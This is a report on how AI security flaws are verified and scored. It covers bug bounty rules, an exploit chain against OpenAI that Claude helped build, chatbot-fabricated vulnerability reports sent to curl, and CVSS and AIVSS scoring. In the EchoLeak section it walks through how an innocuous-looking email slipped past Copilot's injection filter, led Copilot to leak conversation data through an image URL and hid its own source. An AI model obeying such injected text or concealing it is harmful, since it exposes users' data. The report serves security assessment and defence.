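OpenAI is unusual among companies whose rules are public in setting a minimum rate of reproducibility. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds, such as those concerning biological weapons.

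OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many tries are needed to test whether an attack meets the 50% threshold. With ten tries, an attack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and so appearing to qualify, while one that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of falling short. With 100 tries, the chance of each error is about 3% or less.

A high threshold keeps engineers from wasting days on a fluke and helps them tell quickly whether a repair has worked. But 50% is much too high as a measure of danger. An email attack that worked one time in ten would miss the threshold and could still hijack about 1,000 of 10,000 assistants. The threshold determines which reports qualify for the programme, and customers should not read it as the point at which an attack becomes serious.

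Anthropic's main bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The rules it posted on 7 May 2026 require a report to include reproducible steps and a working proof of concept, and the company may close false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. The rules set no minimum success rate.

Anthropic runs a separate scheme for jailbreaks, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its filters. Participants must use the jailbreak to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions supplied by Anthropic, which grades the answers for detail and accuracy. This scheme has no minimum rate either, but the fixed questions serve a similar purpose because they prevent a participant who gets one lucky answer from basing the whole claim on the question that produced it.

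For a Copilot bounty that ran in February and March 2026, Microsoft required the flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version, but again set no minimum success rate. It excluded prompt injection that affected only the attacker. It also paid more for better evidence, offering $30,000 for a high-quality report of a critical code-injection flaw and $10,000 for a low-quality one.

SecurityWeek reports that Google treats prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as content issues and excludes them from its AI bounty, but still encourages people to report them. In an earlier review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google called reproducibility "key" to giving its product teams something they could act on. About one in six of the AI reports it had received led to a change, roughly the same share as in its wider bounty programme.

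All these companies want proof, but they also limit how far a researcher may go to get it. In Microsoft's example, a researcher may show that a database flaw gives them administrator access, but may not use that access to run commands on the server. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it, and forbids attacks that compromise anyone else's account. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, any victim accounts in OpenAI's safety programme must be test accounts that the researcher owns. These limits protect customers, but because of them an honest researcher may have to infer a flaw's worst consequences.

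### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

In July 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the security-tools company Hacktron, went further than such rules usually allow by carrying out a full demonstration on a live target. Their report *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how they reached OpenAI's private code from its public help forum.

The attack combined two flaws. OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, software that used an outside library to process certain uploaded images. The forum's copy of the library lacked a security fix, so a specially made image gave the researchers control of the forum's server. They then used a flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system to get into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. Some of those people worked at OpenAI, and one had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to the company's private code on GitHub.

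By this point the researchers could probably have copied some of OpenAI's code to prove they had reached it. Instead they used the employee's Codex account to open a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before anyone accepts it. Trent (2026) says in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that the pull request was for a README, a text file that describes a project.

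The pull request was strong evidence because OpenAI could check it without trusting the researchers. It appeared inside a system that outsiders can't reach, and OpenAI could look it up by its number. It proved access without anyone having to open private files, and OpenAI could close it afterwards.

The timing also supports the account. The team took control of the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July and sent OpenAI a report between 08:00 and 10:00. They opened the pull request that afternoon, added it to the report and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49 that it had fixed its side, and Discourse had a fix ready two days later. OpenAI paid $6,500, and Jaiswal and colleagues published their account on 13 September, after both fixes.

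Of the four levels of evidence, this attack falls under demonstration on a real product. The public has less direct evidence than OpenAI does, because the researchers removed the link to the pull request when OpenAI asked them to. But OpenAI fixed the problem within a day and paid for the finding.

Some of the team's larger claims went beyond what they tested. A pull request shows that they could propose a change from inside the company, but not that they could have put it into a product, which would normally require someone to accept it. The researchers also wrote that the flaw could "theoretically" have opened connected services such as Slack and email. That is plausible for users who had connected them, but the researchers inferred it from how the accounts worked.

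Both flaws described in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) were in ordinary software, although the article presented the case as adding to concerns about the vulnerability of large language models. The researchers did not need to trick ChatGPT. This made the demonstration much easier to repeat than a prompt injection, because a faulty sign-in system usually behaves the same way on every attempt.

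In *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), the variable part was the AI that helped the attackers. Bradbury reports that the team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find the image flaw but could not get a reliable exploit from it. After Anthropic released Opus 5, the team used it to get a working exploit overnight. According to Trent, the older model had failed over several sessions, while a new session with Opus 5 produced a first working version in about three hours. This is good evidence that Opus 5 could produce the exploit, but a handful of sessions is too few to estimate how often it would succeed. The researchers also chose the target themselves and recognised that the forum could be a way into OpenAI.

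The final step may not have been necessary. OpenAI already had a report that morning and could have worked out which employees had connected their accounts to private code. The pull request removed any doubt, but getting it meant taking over a real employee's account. OpenAI also noted that its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that it paid only for the flaw on its own side. Another researcher might not get such a tolerant response.

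### curl and the cost of false reports

Hacktron gave OpenAI something it could check in minutes. By contrast, the volunteers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program found on billions of devices, have often received long, confident reports of flaws that do not exist.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, began writing publicly about the problem in January 2024. One reporter claimed that curl could copy too much data into a fixed-size area of memory, using the right technical language and proposing a fix. But the code already checked the data's length before copying it, and when Stenberg asked about this, the reporter replied fluently without answering the question. A 2025 report referred to a function that was not in the code.

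A person can produce such a report with a chatbot in a few minutes, while Stenberg estimated that each one occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour to a few hours. He wrote that more than 15% of reports had once turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. If three people each spend an hour on every report, that drop means finding one real vulnerability takes at least 60 person-hours, up from about 20.

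In May 2025 curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and Stenberg said the project would ban people who sent in made-up findings. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying bounties, after paying more than $100,000 since 2019. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to submit unchecked reports. A real drawback is that careful researchers also lost a reward.

In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible bugs that AI tools had helped to find, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. Most of the bugs were not security vulnerabilities, but they were real, so AI alone does not explain the large number of unverified reports. Sherrets and Singh, in *Patch the Planet*, blame automated tools that make it easier to file a report than to confirm one. They work for HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, but curl's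 experience fits their explanation. Their article announces HackerOne's part in a project that OpenAI launched with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI says in its own *Patch the Planet* (2026) that security engineers review the AI's findings so that volunteers don't have to do all the checking.

Requiring a working proof of concept, as Anthropic does, moves some of the work of checking a report back to the reporter. That requirement would have stopped the report about memory copying, because no input could have caused the failure. A chatbot can still get past it by writing a test program that crashes because of bugs in the program itself and attributing the crash to curl. The proof therefore has to run against the product as released, and someone other than the chatbot has to watch it run.

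### When the method stays secret

A finder may have good reason not to publish a proof, for example when the flaw is unpatched. Outsiders then have to judge a claim they can't test. The best substitute for a public proof is confirmation from someone who has seen the evidence, can assess it and doesn't benefit if the claim is true. A vendor that fixes a flaw in its own product nearly meets this standard, because it would usually prefer the report to be wrong.

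Publishing a hash can help with a different problem, that people may change their story later. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash if the formula is well designed. A researcher can publish the hash today and the file in six months, and anyone can then run the formula and check that they match. Anthropic did this in 2026 for some of the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

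A matching hash proves that the researcher had exactly that file when the hash appeared, but not that anything in the file is true. The number of hashes they published also matters, because someone could publish hashes of ten conflicting predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. A very short file also needs some random characters. If it contained only the name of an algorithm, an outsider could hash every likely name until one matched.

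A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that they have a valid result without revealing it, but secrecy can go wrong even with such tools. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff writes that Google kept a major quantum computing result secret to prevent misuse, and that this "backfired".

The largest recent test of public trust in a withheld finding involves flaws that AI found in cryptography rather than flaws in an AI system. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer standards that the US agency NIST has chosen to resist quantum computers. They had reported the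 findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name an algorithm, describe a method, say exactly when they found the weaknesses, or publish a hash.

There are good reasons to believe that the weaknesses exist. Two competing companies made the claim together, and both are bringing forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is a lot of work to do just for publicity. "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The agency relied on a US briefing, so this is a check by a second government rather than an independent discovery. But the agency has the expertise to recognise a bad argument, and it doesn't sell AI models.

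The severity of the flaws is much less clear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if, for example, an attack were possible but still too expensive for most attackers. Outsiders cannot tell whether this explains the difference, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the notices.

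Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break a standard completely. Without that information, people online claimed that the widely used RSA system had been broken, or that banks were days from disaster. Anthropic's recent publication of separate work on theoretical weaknesses in two of the quantum-resistant algorithms added to the confusion. Other cryptographers can check that work for mistakes, but the companies say the secret findings are unrelated to it, so even a flawless published paper is no evidence of how serious the secret findings are.

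The companies also have interests in how people receive the news. Such a discovery advertises the power of their models, and they argued in their statement against slowing legitimate research in cryptography. These interests are a reason to wait for evidence before accepting the companies' account of how dangerous the weaknesses are, whether it is alarming or reassuring. They don't make the claim itself false, and the British confirmation supports it.

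Mathematical flaws are easier to verify after a delay than flaws in AI products. If the companies publish their methods in two years, cryptographers will be able to check them against the same algorithms. By then, the vendor of an AI product may have replaced the model that had the flaw. A hash can show that the researcher's record of what happened hasn't been altered, but it doesn't preserve the system for others to test.

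If a researcher keeps an attack on an AI system secret, the claim that it works needs to be checked while the affected version still exists. One way is for an outside referee to choose a harmless target, such as making the assistant send a particular sentence to a test mailbox. The researcher then runs the attack a fixed number of times while the referee counts the successes. The referee can publish the model version, the permissions, and the numbers of attempts and successes, but withhold the attack text until the vendor has fixed the flaw.

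## How is the severity of an AI flaw scored?

A vendor that confirms a flaw usually publishes a severity score with it, and many readers look only at that score. The number can seem more exact than it is. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used the same version of CVSS to score EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. They answered six of the eight CVSS questions the same way, but Microsoft's score was 9.3 and the NVD's was 7.5.

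### What EchoLeak showed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. It then gives a language model the question along with any text that seems relevant. Anyone can email an employee, so an outsider can put text where Copilot may find it.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim stole data through Microsoft's Copilot. They wrote an email that read like ordinary advice to an employee, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions, putting sensitive information from the conversation into the web address of an image in its answer. The browser then requested the image automatically, which sent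 the information to the researchers through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link.

This was a demonstration on a real product, the third of the four levels of evidence. The attack could reach anything Copilot had loaded into the conversation, including the chat history and any documents it had fetched, but the attacker could not search the company's files at will. Aim's email covered many workplace topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for many questions. Aim did not publish how many attempts it made or how many succeeded.

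Aim, which also sells protection against such attacks, presented EchoLeak as the first of its kind. Willison (2025) instead described it in a blog post as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was made public on 11 June, well past the usual 90 days after a report. Microsoft assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

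Accounts of Microsoft's statement about victims differ slightly. According to Ravia, Microsoft "confirmed that no customers were affected". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says more weakly that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the stolen data in Aim's demonstration passed through one of its services. But Aim's report repeats the assurance without explaining how Microsoft checked, so it is safer to conclude only that nobody has reported an attack.

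In the subtitle of *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the flaw a "real-world" exploit. This is correct in the sense that the attack worked on a product in use, but a hurried reader could think that criminals had used it, and the paper reports no evidence of that.

### Calculating the two scores

Both scores use version 3.1 of CVSS, which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit for security response teams. An assessor answers eight questions about the flaw, and most answers have a fixed numerical value. The table shows both sets of answers from the CVE record, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, with the values from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*.

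| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| How complex is it? | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Must another person take part? | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component's security scope? | Yes ("changed") | No ("unchanged") |
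| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

The first four answers give the exploitability part of the score, which is the same for both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three answers combine into an impact sub-score, ISS:

ISS = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

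The CVSS impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56 using the NVD's ratings and 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568 using Microsoft's.

If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × ISS, and the base score is the sum of impact and exploitability. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth and caps the result at 10. The NVD's calculation is therefore:

6.42 × 0.56 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

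If the scope changes, the formula for impact is different, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Microsoft's answers give an impact of 4.717, and so a base score of:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

Both published scores are correct for the answers they are based on. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "High" and scores of 9.0 or above as "Critical", so the two disputed answers also put the flaw in different categories.

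### Three debatable answers

Scope is the more important of the two disagreements. The scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different authority protects. An authority is whatever enforces the access rules, such as an operating system. One could argue that the scope stayed the same because Copilot and the documents it reads are both parts of Microsoft 365, and Copilot had permission to read them. One could also treat the mailbox or the browser as a separate component from Copilot, in which case the harm crossed a boundary. The CVE record contains each organisation's answer but not its reasons.

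Aim's report claims a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, which is more severe than Microsoft's rating of "low" or the NVD's "none". The attack did control part of Copilot's answer and could make Copilot leave out any mention of the malicious email, which supports Microsoft's rating. Nobody showed the attack altering a stored file, so the evidence also supports the NVD's rating if integrity means the integrity of the company's records.

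Microsoft and the NVD agree that no other person needs to take part, but this answer is also open to question. FIRST says it depends on whether an attacker can succeed at will or "a separate user (or user-initiated process) must participate in some manner". In Reddy and Gujral's description of the attack, the victim has to ask Copilot something after the email arrives, so an employee who never used Copilot would be safe. The usual defence is that the victim only does normal work and makes no mistake, which is what most security engineers mean by "zero-click". This is reasonable, but FIRST's definition does not clearly exempt normal work.

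The table shows how much these answers matter, with the other five held constant.

| Scope | Integrity loss | Another person needed? | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Low | No | 9.3 (Microsoft) |
| Changed | None | No | 8.6 |
| Unchanged | Low | No | 8.2 |
| Unchanged | None | No | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Changed | Low | Yes | 8.2 |
| Unchanged | None | Yes | 6.5 |

A careful assessor could defend any score from 6.5 ("Medium") to 9.3 ("Critical") without disputing a single fact about what Aim did.

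Microsoft's answers have also varied between flaws in the same product. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later Copilot flaw with the same answers that Microsoft gave for EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another with the NVD's combination of answers and a score of 7.5. Both flaws could disclose information over a network. The public descriptions are too short for outsiders to tell whether the flaws differed enough to justify different scores.

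FIRST's experts sorted combinations of answers into severity categories, then fitted the formula's numbers to match, accepting errors of up to half a point. As a result, FIRST says, a combination meant to be "High" can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, 9.3, is at the top of that range.

### Adjusting for unproven exploit code

CVSS 3.1 has an optional second step for facts that change over time. It multiplies the base score by three numbers, for the maturity of any exploit code, the state of the repair, and confidence in the report. Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak includes all three: exploit code "unproven" (0.91), an official fix (0.95) and a confirmed report (1). The adjusted score is:

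9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1

Few people saw this figure, because the headline score in the record is the unadjusted 9.3.

"Unproven" is an odd rating for EchoLeak, because it means that no exploit code is available or that the exploit is theoretical, and Aim had a working proof of concept in January. Microsoft may have meant that no code was publicly available, but Aim published a detailed account on the day of the advisory, and Microsoft still had the rating in its entry after an update in February 2026. Changing the rating to "proof of concept" (0.94) would raise the adjusted score to 8.4.

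The adjustment is small, and a flaw with a base score of 10 would still score 8.0 with all three numbers at their lowest values. A complete repair lowers the score by only 5%, so EchoLeak is still rated "High" at 8.1 even though attackers can no longer use it. A reader who wants to know whether a flaw is still dangerous has to look at the repair itself.

### What a base score leaves out

A CVSS base score rates a flaw in what FIRST calls the "reasonable worst case". The assessor assumes that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's usual defences, and ignores whether anyone has attacked a customer. CVSS also leaves out the number of customers, financial losses and threats to life, which FIRST expects organisations to weigh separately.

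CVSS also has no metric for how often an attack succeeds, which is a gap when scoring AI flaws. It rates attack complexity "low" if an attacker can expect "repeatable success" and "high" if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. A prompt injection that works one time in ten fits neither rating well. But the choice affects the score. If Microsoft had rated EchoLeak's complexity "high", its base score would have been 7.5 instead of 9.3. Aim's success rate would have helped in making that choice.

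Jailbreaks fit the formula even less well. If a chatbot explains how to make a chemical weapon, the three impact answers are all "none", so CVSS 3.1 gives a base score of zero, whatever happens afterwards. An assessor could argue that the model's integrity suffered, but the resulting score would reflect damage to the chatbot, not to the people at risk. Version 4.0 partly fixes this by letting assessors count harm to human safety among the effects on other systems.

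### Measures of evidence and likelihood

Version 4.0 of CVSS replaces the three adjustments with one, exploit maturity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* says that it dropped the measures for the state of the repair and confidence in the report. Exploit maturity has three main values: "attacked", "proof of concept" and "unreported". If nobody sets a value, the score is calculated as if it were "attacked", the most severe of the three.

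The version 4.0 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* allows the reduction for "unreported" only if there has been no exploitation and no proof-of-concept code or instructions are public. EchoLeak would not qualify after June 2025 and belongs under "proof of concept", because Aim's account is detailed enough to count as instructions. This rule is clearer than the one in version 3.1, but Rapid7 (2023), a security company, notes that the affected organisation has to set the value. A customer who just copies the vendor's base score loses the information about exploitation.

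The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts the probability that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days, such as the 1.7% for the EDK II network-boot flaw. On 16 November 2026 its forecast for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of catalogued flaws. Microsoft had repaired Copilot on its own servers a year and a half earlier, and customers cannot run an old copy. EchoLeak's forecast was still about four times as high as the one for the EDK II firmware flaw, which many servers still had.

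EPSS is designed to help people sort through thousands of flaws, and one absurd result does not make it useless for that. But it is a poor guide to a flaw in a hosted AI service unless the reader first checks whether the flaw still exists. It also measures the likelihood of exploitation, which is very different from severity. The later Copilot flaw with the same CVSS answers as EchoLeak had an EPSS forecast of only about 0.5%.

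Defenders can look for evidence of past attacks in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String*, a guide for security staff by anpa1200, says that CISA adds only flaws with confirmed exploitation. A listing is therefore strong evidence that a flaw has reached the fourth level. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since an attack can go unnoticed or unconfirmed. anpa1200 also warns against using an EPSS forecast to decide whether a flaw counts as "attacked", because even a high probability of an attack doesn't show that one has happened.

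Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of an overall score. The answers to a series of questions lead to an action, such as watching for news or repairing the flaw at once. The questions in CISA's version cover whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the affected system. A hospital and a small shop can therefore reach different decisions about the same flaw.

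CISA publishes its answers to the first three questions. For EchoLeak they are "none" for exploitation, "yes" for automation and "total" for technical impact. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which keeps a history of changes to the record, shows that CISA first entered the impact as "partial" on 11 June. By 14 June, CISA had changed it to "total", the only other option.

The "none" is harder to defend, because it also means that no public proof of concept exists, and Aim had published its account three days before the current answers. "Proof of concept" would have been more accurate. Still, the problem is easy to spot because the answers are separate, so a reader can disagree with one without working out how it affected a total.

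### Microsoft's severity classes for AI

Microsoft also rates flaws by its own rules, and its ratings can differ from CVSS ratings. It gave the Copilot flaw that scored 7.5 a rating of "Critical", although CVSS calls that score "High". In August 2023 it extended these rules to AI by adding three categories, described in its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The binding definitions are in a separate table.

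The first category, inference manipulation, covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. One type is command injection, in which an attacker's instructions make the model depart from its intended behaviour. The change in behaviour must be substantial, such as performing a completely different task, so merely getting text into a prompt does not qualify. The other type is input perturbation, in which small changes to valid inputs consistently produce wrong outputs. A researcher who reports this must show an effect on security, since a few wrong answers are not enough.

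Model manipulation covers tampering with the data, the model or its training code during training. Microsoft requires a "demonstrable impact on the final model". Someone who claims to have planted a backdoor would have to show that it is present in the finished model and that specific inputs trigger it.

The third category, inferential information disclosure, covers attacks in which someone infers secrets from a model's answers. An attacker might learn whether one person's medical record was in the training data, recover another user's input, or copy the model itself. These attacks often produce guesses, so Microsoft counts a report only if the attacker can be accurate and confident enough. Severity then depends on how sensitive the information is.

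For the first two categories, severity depends mainly on who is affected. Microsoft treats a flaw as out of scope if only the attacker sees the manipulated response, and rates it higher if the response reaches other users or affects decisions about them. EchoLeak fits the first category well, and its CVE description calls it "AI command injection". It also met the condition about other users, because the attacker's text made Copilot leak somebody else's data.

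These rules have the same gap for jailbreaks as many bug bounties, but they require evidence for the part of an AI claim that is most likely to be speculative. A suspicion that someone could have poisoned a model does not qualify, no matter how serious the consequences would be.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

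AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw worse. In an example from OWASP, an attacker can manipulate a database into revealing its contents. This is serious in a tool that only produces reports, but worse in an agent that can read the contents, understand them and email them to a competitor.

The calculation starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an "agentic uplift":

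Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if there is a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. If the assessor does not choose values, the threat multiplier defaults to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1.

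Scoring EchoLeak this way requires several assumptions, the first of which concerns the base score. AIVSS does not accept CVSS 3.1 scores, and *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry for the flaw from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the 4.0 score as "Pending analysis". The 4.0 formula gives 8.7 for a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges or help from another person and causes a high loss of confidentiality but no other loss. These inputs are the NVD's judgements for version 3.1, carried over to 4.0.

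The ratings below apply OWASP's definitions to Copilot as it behaved in Aim's attack.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | 0.5 | It searched and answered by itself but could not send the data by email |
| Power of its tools | 0 | The attack used only its ability to read |
| Control by ordinary language | 0.5 | Language drove searches and answers, not other actions |
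| Use of context | 1 | It drew on email, files and chats |
| Unpredictability | 1 | Its answers varied and the safeguards around them failed |
| Opacity | 0.5 | It could leave the malicious email out of its sources; how much its logs recorded is unknown |
| Lasting memory | 0.5 | The attack used the current conversation |
| Changing identity | 0 | It kept the employee's own permissions |
| Work with other agents | 0 | No other agent took part |
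| Changing itself | 0 | It did not alter its own code or settings |
| Factor sum | 4.0 | |

Aim's account counts as a detailed walkthrough, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The defences failed, so the mitigation factor before Microsoft's repair is 1. The result is:

Uplift = (10 − 8.7) × 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.504

AIVSS = (8.7 + 0.504) × 1 = 9.204, which rounds to 9.2

EchoLeak is therefore "Critical" under AIVSS, but the ten ratings contribute little to its score, which would be 8.7 if every rating were 0 and 10.0 if every rating were 1. Ratings that add up to 2 are enough to move the flaw from "High" to "Critical".

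Evidence of real attacks makes even less difference. The score is still 9.2 after rounding with the multiplier for a flaw that attackers are using, and 9.0, still "Critical", with the multiplier for a purely theoretical flaw. AIVSS also has no value for a complete repair, so the strongest mitigation lowers EchoLeak's score only to 6.2, as if some of the flaw remained.

OWASP cautions that AIVSS scores are ordinal, which means that they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. It therefore tells assessors not to average scores or read the decimals as real differences in risk. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7, for example, should be treated as equal because both are "Critical".

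The caveat weakens the equation as well as its results. The ten ratings are also ordinal, and adding them assumes that moving from "none" to "partial" on memory matters as much as the same move on tools, which OWASP has not shown. OWASP describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional figure that its contributors agreed on and that data from real use should eventually correct. EchoLeak's score of 9.2 is best read as a Critical rating that depends on these assumptions.

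### Do AI factors inflate the scores?

A critic could object that AIVSS raises scores for harms that nobody has demonstrated. EchoLeak is a poor test of that objection, because its base score was already high and Aim had demonstrated the attack. Scores rise much more for minor flaws, because the increase is a share of the gap between the base score and 10.

In one OWASP example, CVSS rates a flaw 2.1 ("Low") and AIVSS rates it 7.1 ("High"). The AIVSS score is based on a factor sum of 6.5 and the default multiplier, which assumes that someone has a working exploit. With the multiplier for a theoretical flaw, the score would be 4.7 ("Medium"). In another example, a programming error leaves gaps in an agent's activity logs. The score rises from 5.3 to 8.3, although the scenario has no attacker.

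All ten worked examples use the default values. Three are "Critical" by their CVSS base scores, and seven are "Critical" under AIVSS. The scenarios are imagined, as is normal for a manual, but a security team that relied on the defaults could easily end up with a list of flaws that nearly all looked urgent.

OWASP replies that the old distinction between a proof of concept and an attack matters less for AI, because many prompt injections are plain sentences that anyone can copy. AI tools can also turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit, which gives defenders less time. In Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, for example, Claude Opus 5 produced a first working exploit in about three hours.

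This is a good reason to give "proof of concept" nearly the same weight as "attacked", but a weaker reason to assume a proof of concept when nobody has produced one. An AI tool can write an exploit quickly only if the flaw is real, and the maintainers of curl have received many confident reports of flaws that did not exist. The default makes sense for a confirmed flaw whose details are public, but a claim should get 0.5 until someone has tested it.

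OWASP's ten factors themselves are easier to defend, because an assessor can check an agent's permissions before any attack, and those permissions affect how much damage a flaw could cause. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises restricting what the agent can do instead of concentrating on the flaw. Removing an agent's unnecessary permission to send email, for example, is often easy, and it is sensible even if the attack turns out to be impossible.

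An agent's permissions show only what an attack might achieve. Under CVSS 3.1, assessors should limit the impact to an outcome "which they are confident an attacker is able to achieve", but AIVSS adds points for an agent's features without requiring evidence that the attack can use them. Some features may also count twice. In OWASP's first example, the CVSS base score already includes harm to the internal systems connected to the agent, and the factor sum then adds a full point for those connections.

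The critic is therefore right about the defaults and right that the factors describe potential harm. Potential harm is still worth recording, as long as readers can see how much it adds to the score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the answers behind it, but OWASP makes recording the base score, factor sum and multipliers optional. Without these components, a score of 7.1 could come from a serious flaw that criminals are using or from a trivial one in a powerful agent that nobody has managed to attack.

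## How often are AI flaws used in real attacks, and which reports overstated the threat?

Attackers have used flaws in AI software against real victims, but nobody has a reliable count of how often. The best public evidence comes from the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws and from surveys of the web. The catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used at least once. The surveys count pages with text meant to hijack an AI agent, whether or not any agent followed it.

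### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and other applications that use language models. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the web address Langflow uses to check whether code is valid could run code of their choice on the server without logging in. CISA added the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025, according to MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025). In the same record, CISA rates exploitation as "active" and technical impact as "total", and says attackers could automate the attack.

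CISA's catalogue entry, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, gave US federal agencies until 26 May to protect their systems or stop using Langflow. It lists ransomware use as "unknown". GCVE also lists "successful exploitation" with 80% confidence, but its source is CISA's catalogue, so the listing is not independent evidence of exploitation.

This is evidence that the Langflow flaw reached the fourth level, meaning attackers have used it. Like ShadowRay, it is an ordinary software flaw that came from a missing login, so attackers didn't have to fool a model. A count of exploited AI software based on CISA's exploitation field would include Langflow but miss ShadowRay, whose entry lagged behind the attacks.

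The catalogue also doesn't show how many systems were attacked, so Langflow's entry would look the same whether attackers had broken into one server or ten thousand. It covers only flaws with a CVE identifier, which excludes nearly all jailbreaks and many flaws in hosted AI services.

### Prompt injection on the public web

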